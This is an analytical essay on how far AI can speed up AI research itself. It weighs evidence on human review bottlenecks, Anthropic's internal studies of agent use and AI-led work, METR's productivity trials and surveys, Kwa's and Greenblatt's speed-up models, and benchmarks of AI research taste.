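According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, most work on explosive growth doesn't deal with the practical constraints of running an AI lab. Most of Cowen's argument doesn't either, since his forecast is about national income, while a software-only takeoff is about AI capabilities. His forecast could be right even if a takeoff happened, because AI might improve enormously within a few companies while the rest of the economy took decades to make use of it. In his drug example, AI speeds up the search for ideas tenfold, and the delay comes afterwards, at the regulator.

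A lab that finds a better training method can use it in its own research without first persuading patients, customers or university faculty. Its staff aren't slow to adopt AI either, since AI already writes much of Anthropic's code. A researcher who no longer has to write code can switch to checking results the next day, while an economy might need years to retrain its workers, so the higher ceilings in the table are more relevant to a lab. The long record of 2 percent growth is also a poor guide for a lab, because AI software already improves far faster than that.

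Jones and Tonetti's data on separate industries somewhat support this reading. Between 1987 and 2017, productivity in the American computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8 percent a year, compared with a long-run average of 1.2 percent in private business as a whole. The model assumes the same σ for both, so weak links evidently don't make growth slow in every industry. But productivity in the official category that includes software grew by only 1.8 percent a year. That category also covers the rest of publishing, so it may be a poor guide to AI research, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that a lab's productivity will grow like a chip maker's.

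Cowen's O-ring argument applies fully to a lab as long as people choose the research questions and approve the results. A few thousand employees can't give much attention to the output of millions of automated researchers, however good it is. Cowen makes an exception for specialized calculations in which the machine doesn't have to work with people. Fully automated AI research would arguably be such a case, so his argument is about the period before full automation. He could fairly reply that nobody knows how long that period will last.

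Chips and energy could constrain a software-only takeoff more than they constrain Cowen's economy. When energy is scarce, its price rises and companies eventually build more power stations. The economy in Jones and Tonetti's model also keeps adding machines, whereas a software-only takeoff can't add chips. It would also leave little time to find ways around a shortage, while the usual estimates of σ come from economies that had years or decades to adjust.

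Once human labor is no longer the weak link, the σ that matters is the one between AI labor and whatever is still scarce. Bayesian Investor says that σ stops mattering at that point, which is true of the σ between people and machines, but also expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. The scarce input need not be physical. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that once AI labor is abundant, the limit may be the ability to divide research among many agents, coordinate them and combine their results. An AI lab may therefore face one σ between AI agents and human judgment and a very different one between research labor and experiment compute, so a high estimate of the first would be very little guide to the second.

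## Does work pile up at the stages people still run?

If human work limits AI research, unfinished projects should pile up at the stages people still run as AI speeds up the others. This is easiest to check at ordinary software companies, because their systems record who wrote each code change, who reviewed it and how long the review took. AI labs have published less about themselves, and what they have published is harder for outsiders to verify.

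### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds it to the product, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

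The company met its target in the tenth month. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed when their AI use changed with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this comparison, AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it was also due to AI.

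Review capacity grew much more slowly. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because it had more developers, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. As a result, the load per reviewer doubled.

| Measure | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
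| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares by the volume shows that careful review, meaning pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment, grew by roughly two-thirds. That was not much faster than the growth in the number of reviewers, even though AI had multiplied the amount of code being written. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

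Work also waited longer. After the target was set, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge than the same developer's other changes of similar size in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework probably wasn't the reason. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took more than about 66 hours from the first saved edit to the merge. That figure then fell, but mainly because more changes were skipping human review. Among changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than 73 in 2026.

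He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes than before, and they were not especially likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. But these measures miss defects that take months to appear, service failures, and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The changes labeled as AI-written may also have been safer to begin with.

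The company was close to an ideal case because it put no limit on spending for AI tools and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase small enough that it could have been due to chance. The added output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the extra computing from its other work.

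A queue formed, but the company still doubled its output. If every change had needed a careful human reading, as in a formula with σ near 0, volume could not have tripled with only 50% more reviewers. Part of the bottleneck was a rule about who had to approve what, and the company relaxed it.

### From written code to finished software

Merging a change is still an early step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and records of their AI use. It compared developers who adopted each new generation of tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40 percent. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

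Much less of this reached the end of the process. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the developers started only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. The trade publication LeadDev reports a steeper drop from stage to stage, apparently for the most autonomous tools alone: 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more pull requests and 20 percent more releases.

The gain in releases is about what Amdahl's formula would predict. If commits are a fair measure of coding speed, coding became 2.8 times as fast. That would raise releases by 30 percent if coding had taken up about 36 percent of developers' time, which is plausible. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent.

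Demirer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a weak-link effect and estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This is slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed, and it is based on people working with AI tools, whereas the earlier estimates were based on machines in the economy as a whole. Under the ceiling formula, a lab with 90 percent of its tasks automated could raise its output at most 22-fold if σ is 0.25, compared with 27-fold if it is 0.3. However, the estimate is for ordinary software development with the tools available before May 2026. It also reflects how developers had organized their work up to then, and they may find better ways to use code that takes little effort to produce.

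The study also covers four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. People have limited time for apps, so a good new app may simply take users from an old one. This makes the result weak evidence about research, because a better training method doesn't have to compete for people's time to be useful.

### Untested ideas in science

In the natural sciences, testing is often the slow step, so untested ideas could pile up if AI agents propose them faster than laboratories can check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and adds that peer review will need help to keep up. This is a forecast by people who build such systems, so it is weaker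 evidence than the records from software companies.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses would be hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory used to produce twelve hypotheses a month and test ten. With AI, it produces thirty and tests twenty. Its backlog now grows five times as fast, even though it tests twice as many. The backlog would also grow if testing had stayed at the same speed or slowed down. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to count how many hypotheses laboratories tested before and after they adopted AI, and how many turned out to be right.

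Work should pile up less at the stages people run in AI research than in biology or chemistry. AI experiments run on computers, so an agent that proposes an idea can often test it too, without waiting for cells to grow or for a technician to prepare a sample. The agent still has to wait for chips to run the experiments on, and for someone to decide which results to believe.

### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

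The most direct evidence from a leading AI lab is Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study draws on employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and 17 long interviews. It reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. According to 腾讯科技's Chinese summary, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, this figure covers only agents that employees direct, not the groups of agents that run entirely on their own. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research part of the company.

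Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. According to the Korean summary, agents spend about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the same figure as the share of delays that come from waiting for people, which would be a weaker finding. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who criticizes the study, reads it as a share of session time, since he writes that the agents wait longer than they work.

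Employees have responded with "meta-work", the study's term for building tools that show what their agents are doing and monitoring the chains of tasks the agents carry out. Meta-work grew from 10 to 22 percent of employees' time in about a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, this estimate comes from an analysis of chat summaries, so it is less exact than a record of hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year before.

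Managing agents can use up much of the time they save. The scientist in the earlier example saved eight hours of a forty-hour week when an agent took over most of her coding. If her meta-work then grew from 10 to 22 percent of the week, she would lose almost five of those hours, and her researcher speed-up would fall from 1.25 to about 1.09. This estimate is too pessimistic if the agents also do other work for her in that time, as they probably do at Anthropic.

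The study did find that engineers added substantially more code after adopting agents. It compared 192 adopters with 74 engineers who had not adopted them. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. But here too, engineers had not adopted agents at random, and those who expected to benefit most may have adopted them first.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a serious gap because an agent waiting for an answer uses almost no computing power, so its idle time costs the company very little. An engineer who opens ten sessions at once will leave most of them waiting, even if she gets everything she wants from all ten. The 80 percent figure therefore shows that people are scarcer than agents, but not how much faster Anthropic's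 models would improve if agents never had to wait for people.

The half-week of reading has a similar weakness, because nobody needs to read everything. A department head doesn't read every page their staff write, and a good summary of an agent's work may be enough. That depends on how often skipping the full text leads to a serious mistake, which the study's headline figures don't measure.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in this account because it sells the agents it describes. Bot Mutiny notes that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before the company was expected to list on the stock market. Still, the report's conclusion agrees with an earlier Anthropic essay, which, according to The Decoder, cited Amdahl's law and identified human code review as the company's new bottleneck.

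### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of which parts of research agents do, since the hours they work show little about this. The 26 percent figure for AI-led work mentioned earlier comes from this index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measures of how quickly AI is building its own successors. The other two concern the oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

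IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company found about 15,000 model-development tasks in internal work records, messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. The 378 narrowest categories are the basic units. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them.

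The ratings use a scale that Epoch AI proposed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, with levels in between where AI assists, collaborates or leads. AI "leads" if it can do most of the task from a high-level request while a person only supervises. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

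By these figures, at least 64 percent of the work was in the range where Claude collaborates but doesn't lead. In such work people and agents have to keep responding to each other, so agents are likely to spend time waiting. Even in the 26 percent that Claude leads, a person still has to state the goal and supervise. In the rest, people also do or direct more of the steps themselves. Wilmers and colleagues found that managers hiring at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and implementation, which suggests what skills people need for this work. That fits the British AI Security Institute's account of the work that people still do.

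As a rough guide, if 26 percent were the automated task share in the ceiling formula and σ were 0.25, unlimited AI labor on those tasks would make research at most 1.5 times as productive. The real limit could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, because people still have to supervise the tasks it does lead.

The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may overstate how much Claude improved. If Claude was already close to leading many kinds of tasks in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to lead all of them. The percentage could now rise slowly even if Claude keeps improving, because the remaining kinds of tasks may be much harder. Claude may also be close to leading those, and the percentage alone doesn't show which is true.

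Another problem is that Claude supplied the ratings, and it could give too much credit to AI, or too little when someone directed the work in a conversation that no document records. Using a separate model as the rater doesn't remove errors that both models share. The most useful check would be for people who did the tasks to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams, partly to monitor measures like this one.

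A list of tasks from a single month can also go out of date. If researchers keep finding new tasks that only people can do, as in the "expanding pie" view described earlier, the old list will omit them and the index will rise too fast. The company would have to update the list regularly and publish the new human tasks alongside the automated ones.

### A bottleneck, or extra work of little value?

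If a lab's agents write three times as much code but its models improve no faster, good ideas may be waiting for a few busy people. Or the extra code may have been of little use, in which case faster review would only let the lab accept more of it. Either case would produce the same chart, with coding rising steeply and finished products hardly rising at all.

Some of the extra work is minor. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of an earlier study by the company, reports that 27 percent of Claude-assisted work was work nobody would otherwise have done. This included nice-to-have tools and fixes for small annoyances. Engineers had skipped these jobs because they weren't worth the time, so on average the jobs are probably worth less than the work engineers were already doing. But the 27 percent also includes exploratory work, and in research an experiment that once seemed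 too expensive can turn out to be important.

He and colleagues tested whether their company's engineers had merely inflated the count. Pull requests had become larger, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. This is good evidence that developers were doing more real work, though He and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how valuable the added code was. They couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

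A company could settle much of this with an experiment that doubles the reviewing time for randomly chosen teams. If those teams then shipped more products that customers used, or more changes that improved a model, than the other teams did, human review had been holding back valuable work. If they merged more code but nothing else improved, most of the work in the review queue could have waited.

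A lab could also test a random sample of the ideas its researchers had put aside and compare the results with those of the ideas they had chosen. If the rejected ideas did almost as well, the lab was losing a lot by not having more people to pursue them. If they did much worse, the researchers were already picking the best ones, and a longer queue of untested ideas would do little harm. Such a test would be expensive for large training runs but feasible for small ones.

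Progress also depends on the value of each accepted change, which an AI lab can measure by removing the change from its training recipe and seeing how much worse the model becomes. If the number of accepted changes doubles but the average gain from each halves, the lab is progressing no faster. None of the published studies reports a measure like this. They show convincingly that AI has moved pressure onto reviewers and managers, but not how much that pressure slows progress.

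Both explanations can be true. When writing takes little effort, people submit more low-value work, leaving reviewers less time for the work that matters. In that case, better sorting would help more than adding reviewers.

### Is AI review clearing the queue?

Developers already use AI for parts of code review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1 percent of developers had no experience of AI in code review. About 79 percent used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading, and 39 to 46 percent had it draft comments that they then handled themselves. Only 13 to 23 percent let it produce comments on its own. Only a quarter used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13 percent used it to decide which pull requests did.

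The study doesn't support the claim that AI review solves the volume problem. Its interviews suggest that developers may adopt AI review because they face a growing volume of pull requests. Simply comparing developers who use it with those who don't could therefore make AI review look useless or even harmful, because those with the longest queues would use it most. AI review also adds some work, since 89 percent of the developers surveyed check whether the AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

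At the company that He and colleagues followed, AI review helped clear the backlog, largely by replacing human reviewers. The company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Waits became shorter overall, but changes that people read carefully still took longer than before the surge. If the flat rate of reversals means that quality held up, many of the earlier human reviews had added little, and the company lost little by dropping them. If hidden faults are accumulating instead, the company has only put off work that it will have to do later as repairs.

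*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public GitHub repositories from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and measures the share of pull requests that received a formal review from someone other than the author. That share stayed near 80 percent for pull requests without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024, before agents were in use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight.

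The main exception was people who run fleets of agents, whose review rate fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, so part of the difference from other developers comes from who these people are and what they work on. Public code may also be treated differently from a lab's private code, and the analysis can detect only AI use that leaves a trace. But the decline since 2024 suggests that the developers who rely most on agents deal with the review queue by leaving more of their code unreviewed.

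This may be a reasonable choice for code that automatic tests cover well, since a lab can undo a bad change quickly. It is riskier for research conclusions. If a lab wrongly decides that a new training method works, it may discover the mistake only after a months-long training run. That gives the lab a good reason to keep people in charge of that decision for longer than code review, even if everything else has to wait for them.

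## How much more research does faster coding yield?

Faster coding doesn't seem to increase research proportionally, because some of the extra code waits for reviewers. Outsiders can't see how much more research a lab does as a result, but Anthropic has published data on its code output. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Output per person was flat until 2025, when it began to rise as Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, as Claude became able to work alone for longer. Claude now writes most of the merged code.

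Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which gives them one less reason to pad their code.

### From code to research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. He defined the researcher speed-up as how many times faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work, at every task, to get as much done without AI.

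He divides research into coding and everything else, which includes thinking, running experiments, writing and talking to colleagues. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable, and that AI speeds up nothing else. He then combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the CES function with σ equal to 1:

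research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that coding used to take. When σ is 1, people keep dividing their time as before, so the amount of other work doesn't change. Eight times as much code then yields 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research.

By Amdahl's formula, faster coding can at most double the speed of a job that is half coding. Kwa's function gives a larger speedup because a researcher can use faster coding to reduce her other work. For example, she can write more automatic checks and spend less time puzzling over odd results.

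The answer depends heavily on the assumption that coding takes half the time. If it took a third, the same formula would give exactly 2, and if it took 70 percent, 4.3. For the scientist who spends a quarter of her week coding, the formula gives 1.7. Kwa says he is quite unsure of the share and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### Why σ hardly matters here

The ceilings on research output depended heavily on σ, but Kwa's estimate hardly depends on it, because he starts from the amount of code people actually produced. If people write more code only as long as it is worth their time, that amount already reflects how useful the extra code was to them. The table gives his results for an eightfold rise.

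| σ between coding and other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | | |
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5, extra code adds little to research without more of everything else. Researchers therefore move most of the hours they save to other work, and coding falls from half of their time to 17 percent. To write eight times as much code, they must then code 23 times as fast. At σ = 3, code can replace most other work, so they code nearly all day and need to be only about four times as fast to write the same amount. The research gain is about the same in both cases because extra code is less useful where the speed-up is larger.

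The close agreement is partly luck, because the effect of a small change in σ vanishes when code output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

With σ at 0, coding and other work are perfect complements. Suppose coding took half of the scientist's time and now takes none. She then has twice as much time for other work and finishes twice as many projects. Those projects need only twice as much code, so her code output can't rise eightfold. Kwa also thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend just 3.5 percent of their time coding, as σ = 0.3 would imply. He believes σ is at least 0.5, which would rule out strong complementarity.

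That is much higher than the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated from developers on GitHub, although their σ is for AI and human effort rather than for coding and other work. By Kwa's formulas, a σ of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. But someone with good independent reasons to think that coding and other work are strong complements should instead conclude from the eightfold rise that much of the new code is less useful than the old code. Kwa's argument against a low σ works only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and people spend their time well.

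### Is a new line of code worth an old one?

AI probably helps less with code where mistakes are expensive, such as for a large training run. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assumes that the high-stakes speed-up is the cube root of the low-stakes speed-up. If each part took half of the coding time before AI, low-stakes coding must now be about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Research then rises 2.49-fold. Varying the low-stakes share from 30 to 90 percent gives a range of 2.33 to 2.66.

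AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without. Kwa calculates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by his central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, leaves 4.4 times as much code. With two kinds of code, the researcher speed-up is then between 1.84 and 2.08.

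He doubts that wordy AI code inflates the figure more than about twofold. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, then 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He says the newer models aren't much wordier than the earlier ones, so most of the later rise must have another cause. That is reasonable, but the other cause could be that more of the code is of little use.

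Kwa has seen plenty of such code at METR. People there generate web interfaces to watch long agent runs, or redo all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check, and they would never have done either by hand. His model partly accounts for this by assigning less value to each additional line. It doesn't account for researchers who misjudge that value, or who write more code because AI has made it fun.

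Some of the new code is valuable but isn't research. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes to Anthropic's API, which customers' programs use to access its models, and cut one class of errors there a thousandfold. The engineer in charge told Anthropic that a person would have needed four years. Fixes like these presumably count toward the eightfold rise, but they don't lead to a better training method. The count also includes people who build products, because it covers everyone who merged code within a year.

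Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, finds a twofold speed-up for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains is nearly worthless, Anthropic has only around 2.5 times as much real code. The square root of that is about 1.6. Together, these two discounts remove most of the gain, though neither is extreme.

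The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only AI's help with code. If researchers did the rest of their work just 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Weighing all this, Kwa settles on about 2.5 and thinks the true figure is probably above 2. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by having an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of its old and new code.

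### From faster researchers to better models

To get from a researcher speed-up to the smaller overall speed-up, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued with Newman over the milestones in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt sets it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026):

algorithmic progress = (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

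Labor here means the researcher speed-up, and compute means the growth in experiment compute. If both double, the rate of progress doubles. If compute stays the same, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and making progress twice as fast takes a speed-up of about 3.5.

The rule covers only algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in software. Greenblatt attributes about a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. He therefore multiplies the algorithmic speed-up by two-thirds and adds one-third to get the overall speed-up.

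| Researcher speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 2.83 | Kwa's simplest model | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 3.5 | Needed to double algorithmic progress | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | Needed to double overall progress | 2.5 | 2.0 |

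The algorithmic column matters more for a software-only takeoff, but Anthropic's safety threshold refers to overall progress. Kwa suggests that a researcher speed-up of about 3.5 would reach the threshold, but by Greenblatt's own weights it would take a speed-up of 5.3. By the same weights, the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's November assessment corresponds to a researcher speed-up of about 3.7.

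The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible, so a 2.83-fold speed-up would multiply algorithmic progress by between 1.4 and 2.1. He also expects the rule to work only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

Anthropic's own conversion is far more conservative. In its April 2026 system card, a safety report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says staff surveyed put their productivity gain at about 4 times on average. It estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of labor, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and the fourfold gain would speed up progress by only about 1.3 times. Greenblatt is very skeptical of Anthropic's estimate, and notes that even in the AI Futures Project's model, a gain of about 8 times is enough to double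 progress. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it assumes a tighter limit from compute or discounts the survey answers.

### What trials find when developers work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain more directly, through a randomized trial with 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and for nearly every task the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Because the developers defined each task beforehand, writing longer code or splitting a change into several pieces could not make them look more productive.

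The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

This result is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were released before agents could do long tasks alone, and worked on large, mature projects with strict standards, where their own experience mattered a lot. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence from AI labs consists of people's impressions.

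A second trial had problems because developers had come to rely on AI. METR (2026) began it in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each group included a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

METR considers these estimates a poor guide to the real effect and probably too low. More developers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably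 put off more people. Developers who did something else while an agent worked also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample, and of 5 to 25 percent depending on the kind of task and developer. However, no reanalysis can recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

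### What people say about their own speed

Without a clean trial, METR turned to records and surveys. For its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code in January. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. By these estimates, the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with the agent. METR treats this as a soft upper limit and expects the real gain to be much smaller, because the transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent.

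It also measures speed, and faster work is not necessarily more valuable. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of several days, which is an enormous speed-up, but the dashboard may hardly matter to her project. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median reported speed-up was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value, which is closer to what the researcher speed-up is supposed to capture, gave medians between 1.4x and 2x.

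These answers may still be too high. Respondents thought that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable, but around that time METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The trial's developers were a special group, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

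METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans toward thinking this is because its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but they may have corrected too much. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work done only because AI made it easy, such as dashboards. Anthropic finds the estimate plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings.

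Greenblatt thinks a true fourfold gain is very unlikely. If he came to believe it, his median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3. His guess of a 1.55-fold gain is within the range of METR's survey and close to what Rush's discounts imply. Kwa's figure of 2.5 is higher, but it refers to a later quarter and a company that had better models than most of METR's respondents. A researcher speed-up of 1.5 to 2.5 times at Anthropic by mid-2026 fits this evidence better than one of 4 times or more.

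In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees said several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

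## Can AI take over the judgment that people still supply?

If a person has to specify the approach, as in some of those cases at Anthropic, research still has to wait for that person. Once AI can choose the approach too, this bottleneck disappears, whatever the value of σ. AI researchers call the skill of making such choices "research taste". *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, which means choosing the right problem to work on, and tactical taste, which means finding a good way to solve it. Tests from 2026 suggest that AI is much better at the tactical kind.

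### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can replace some human judgment. It gave 20 models eight research problems, each with a score to improve. The problems are secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but in a published example, the task is to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool ten times as large, in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that text predicts clean text in each language.

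The model under test describes experiments in words and writes no code. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments and reports back. Each run gets 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same coding agent. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, and they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

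Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their salaries. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

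Steve Newman had expected AI to learn to choose experiments long after it could run them. On small, well-defined problems, it seems to have learned soon after. Better choices shorten the wait for experiments, which faster coding can't do. In the 20-day research cycle, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would cut that wait from six days to 2.6.

In the same study, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real, because late improvements usually take far more chip time than early ones, so a large saving in time may accompany a small gain in the final score.

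Models are also improving only slowly at predicting the results of experiments, a skill that would let a lab skip many of them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random noise allows. On the present trend, they would not close 90 percent of it until late 2030.

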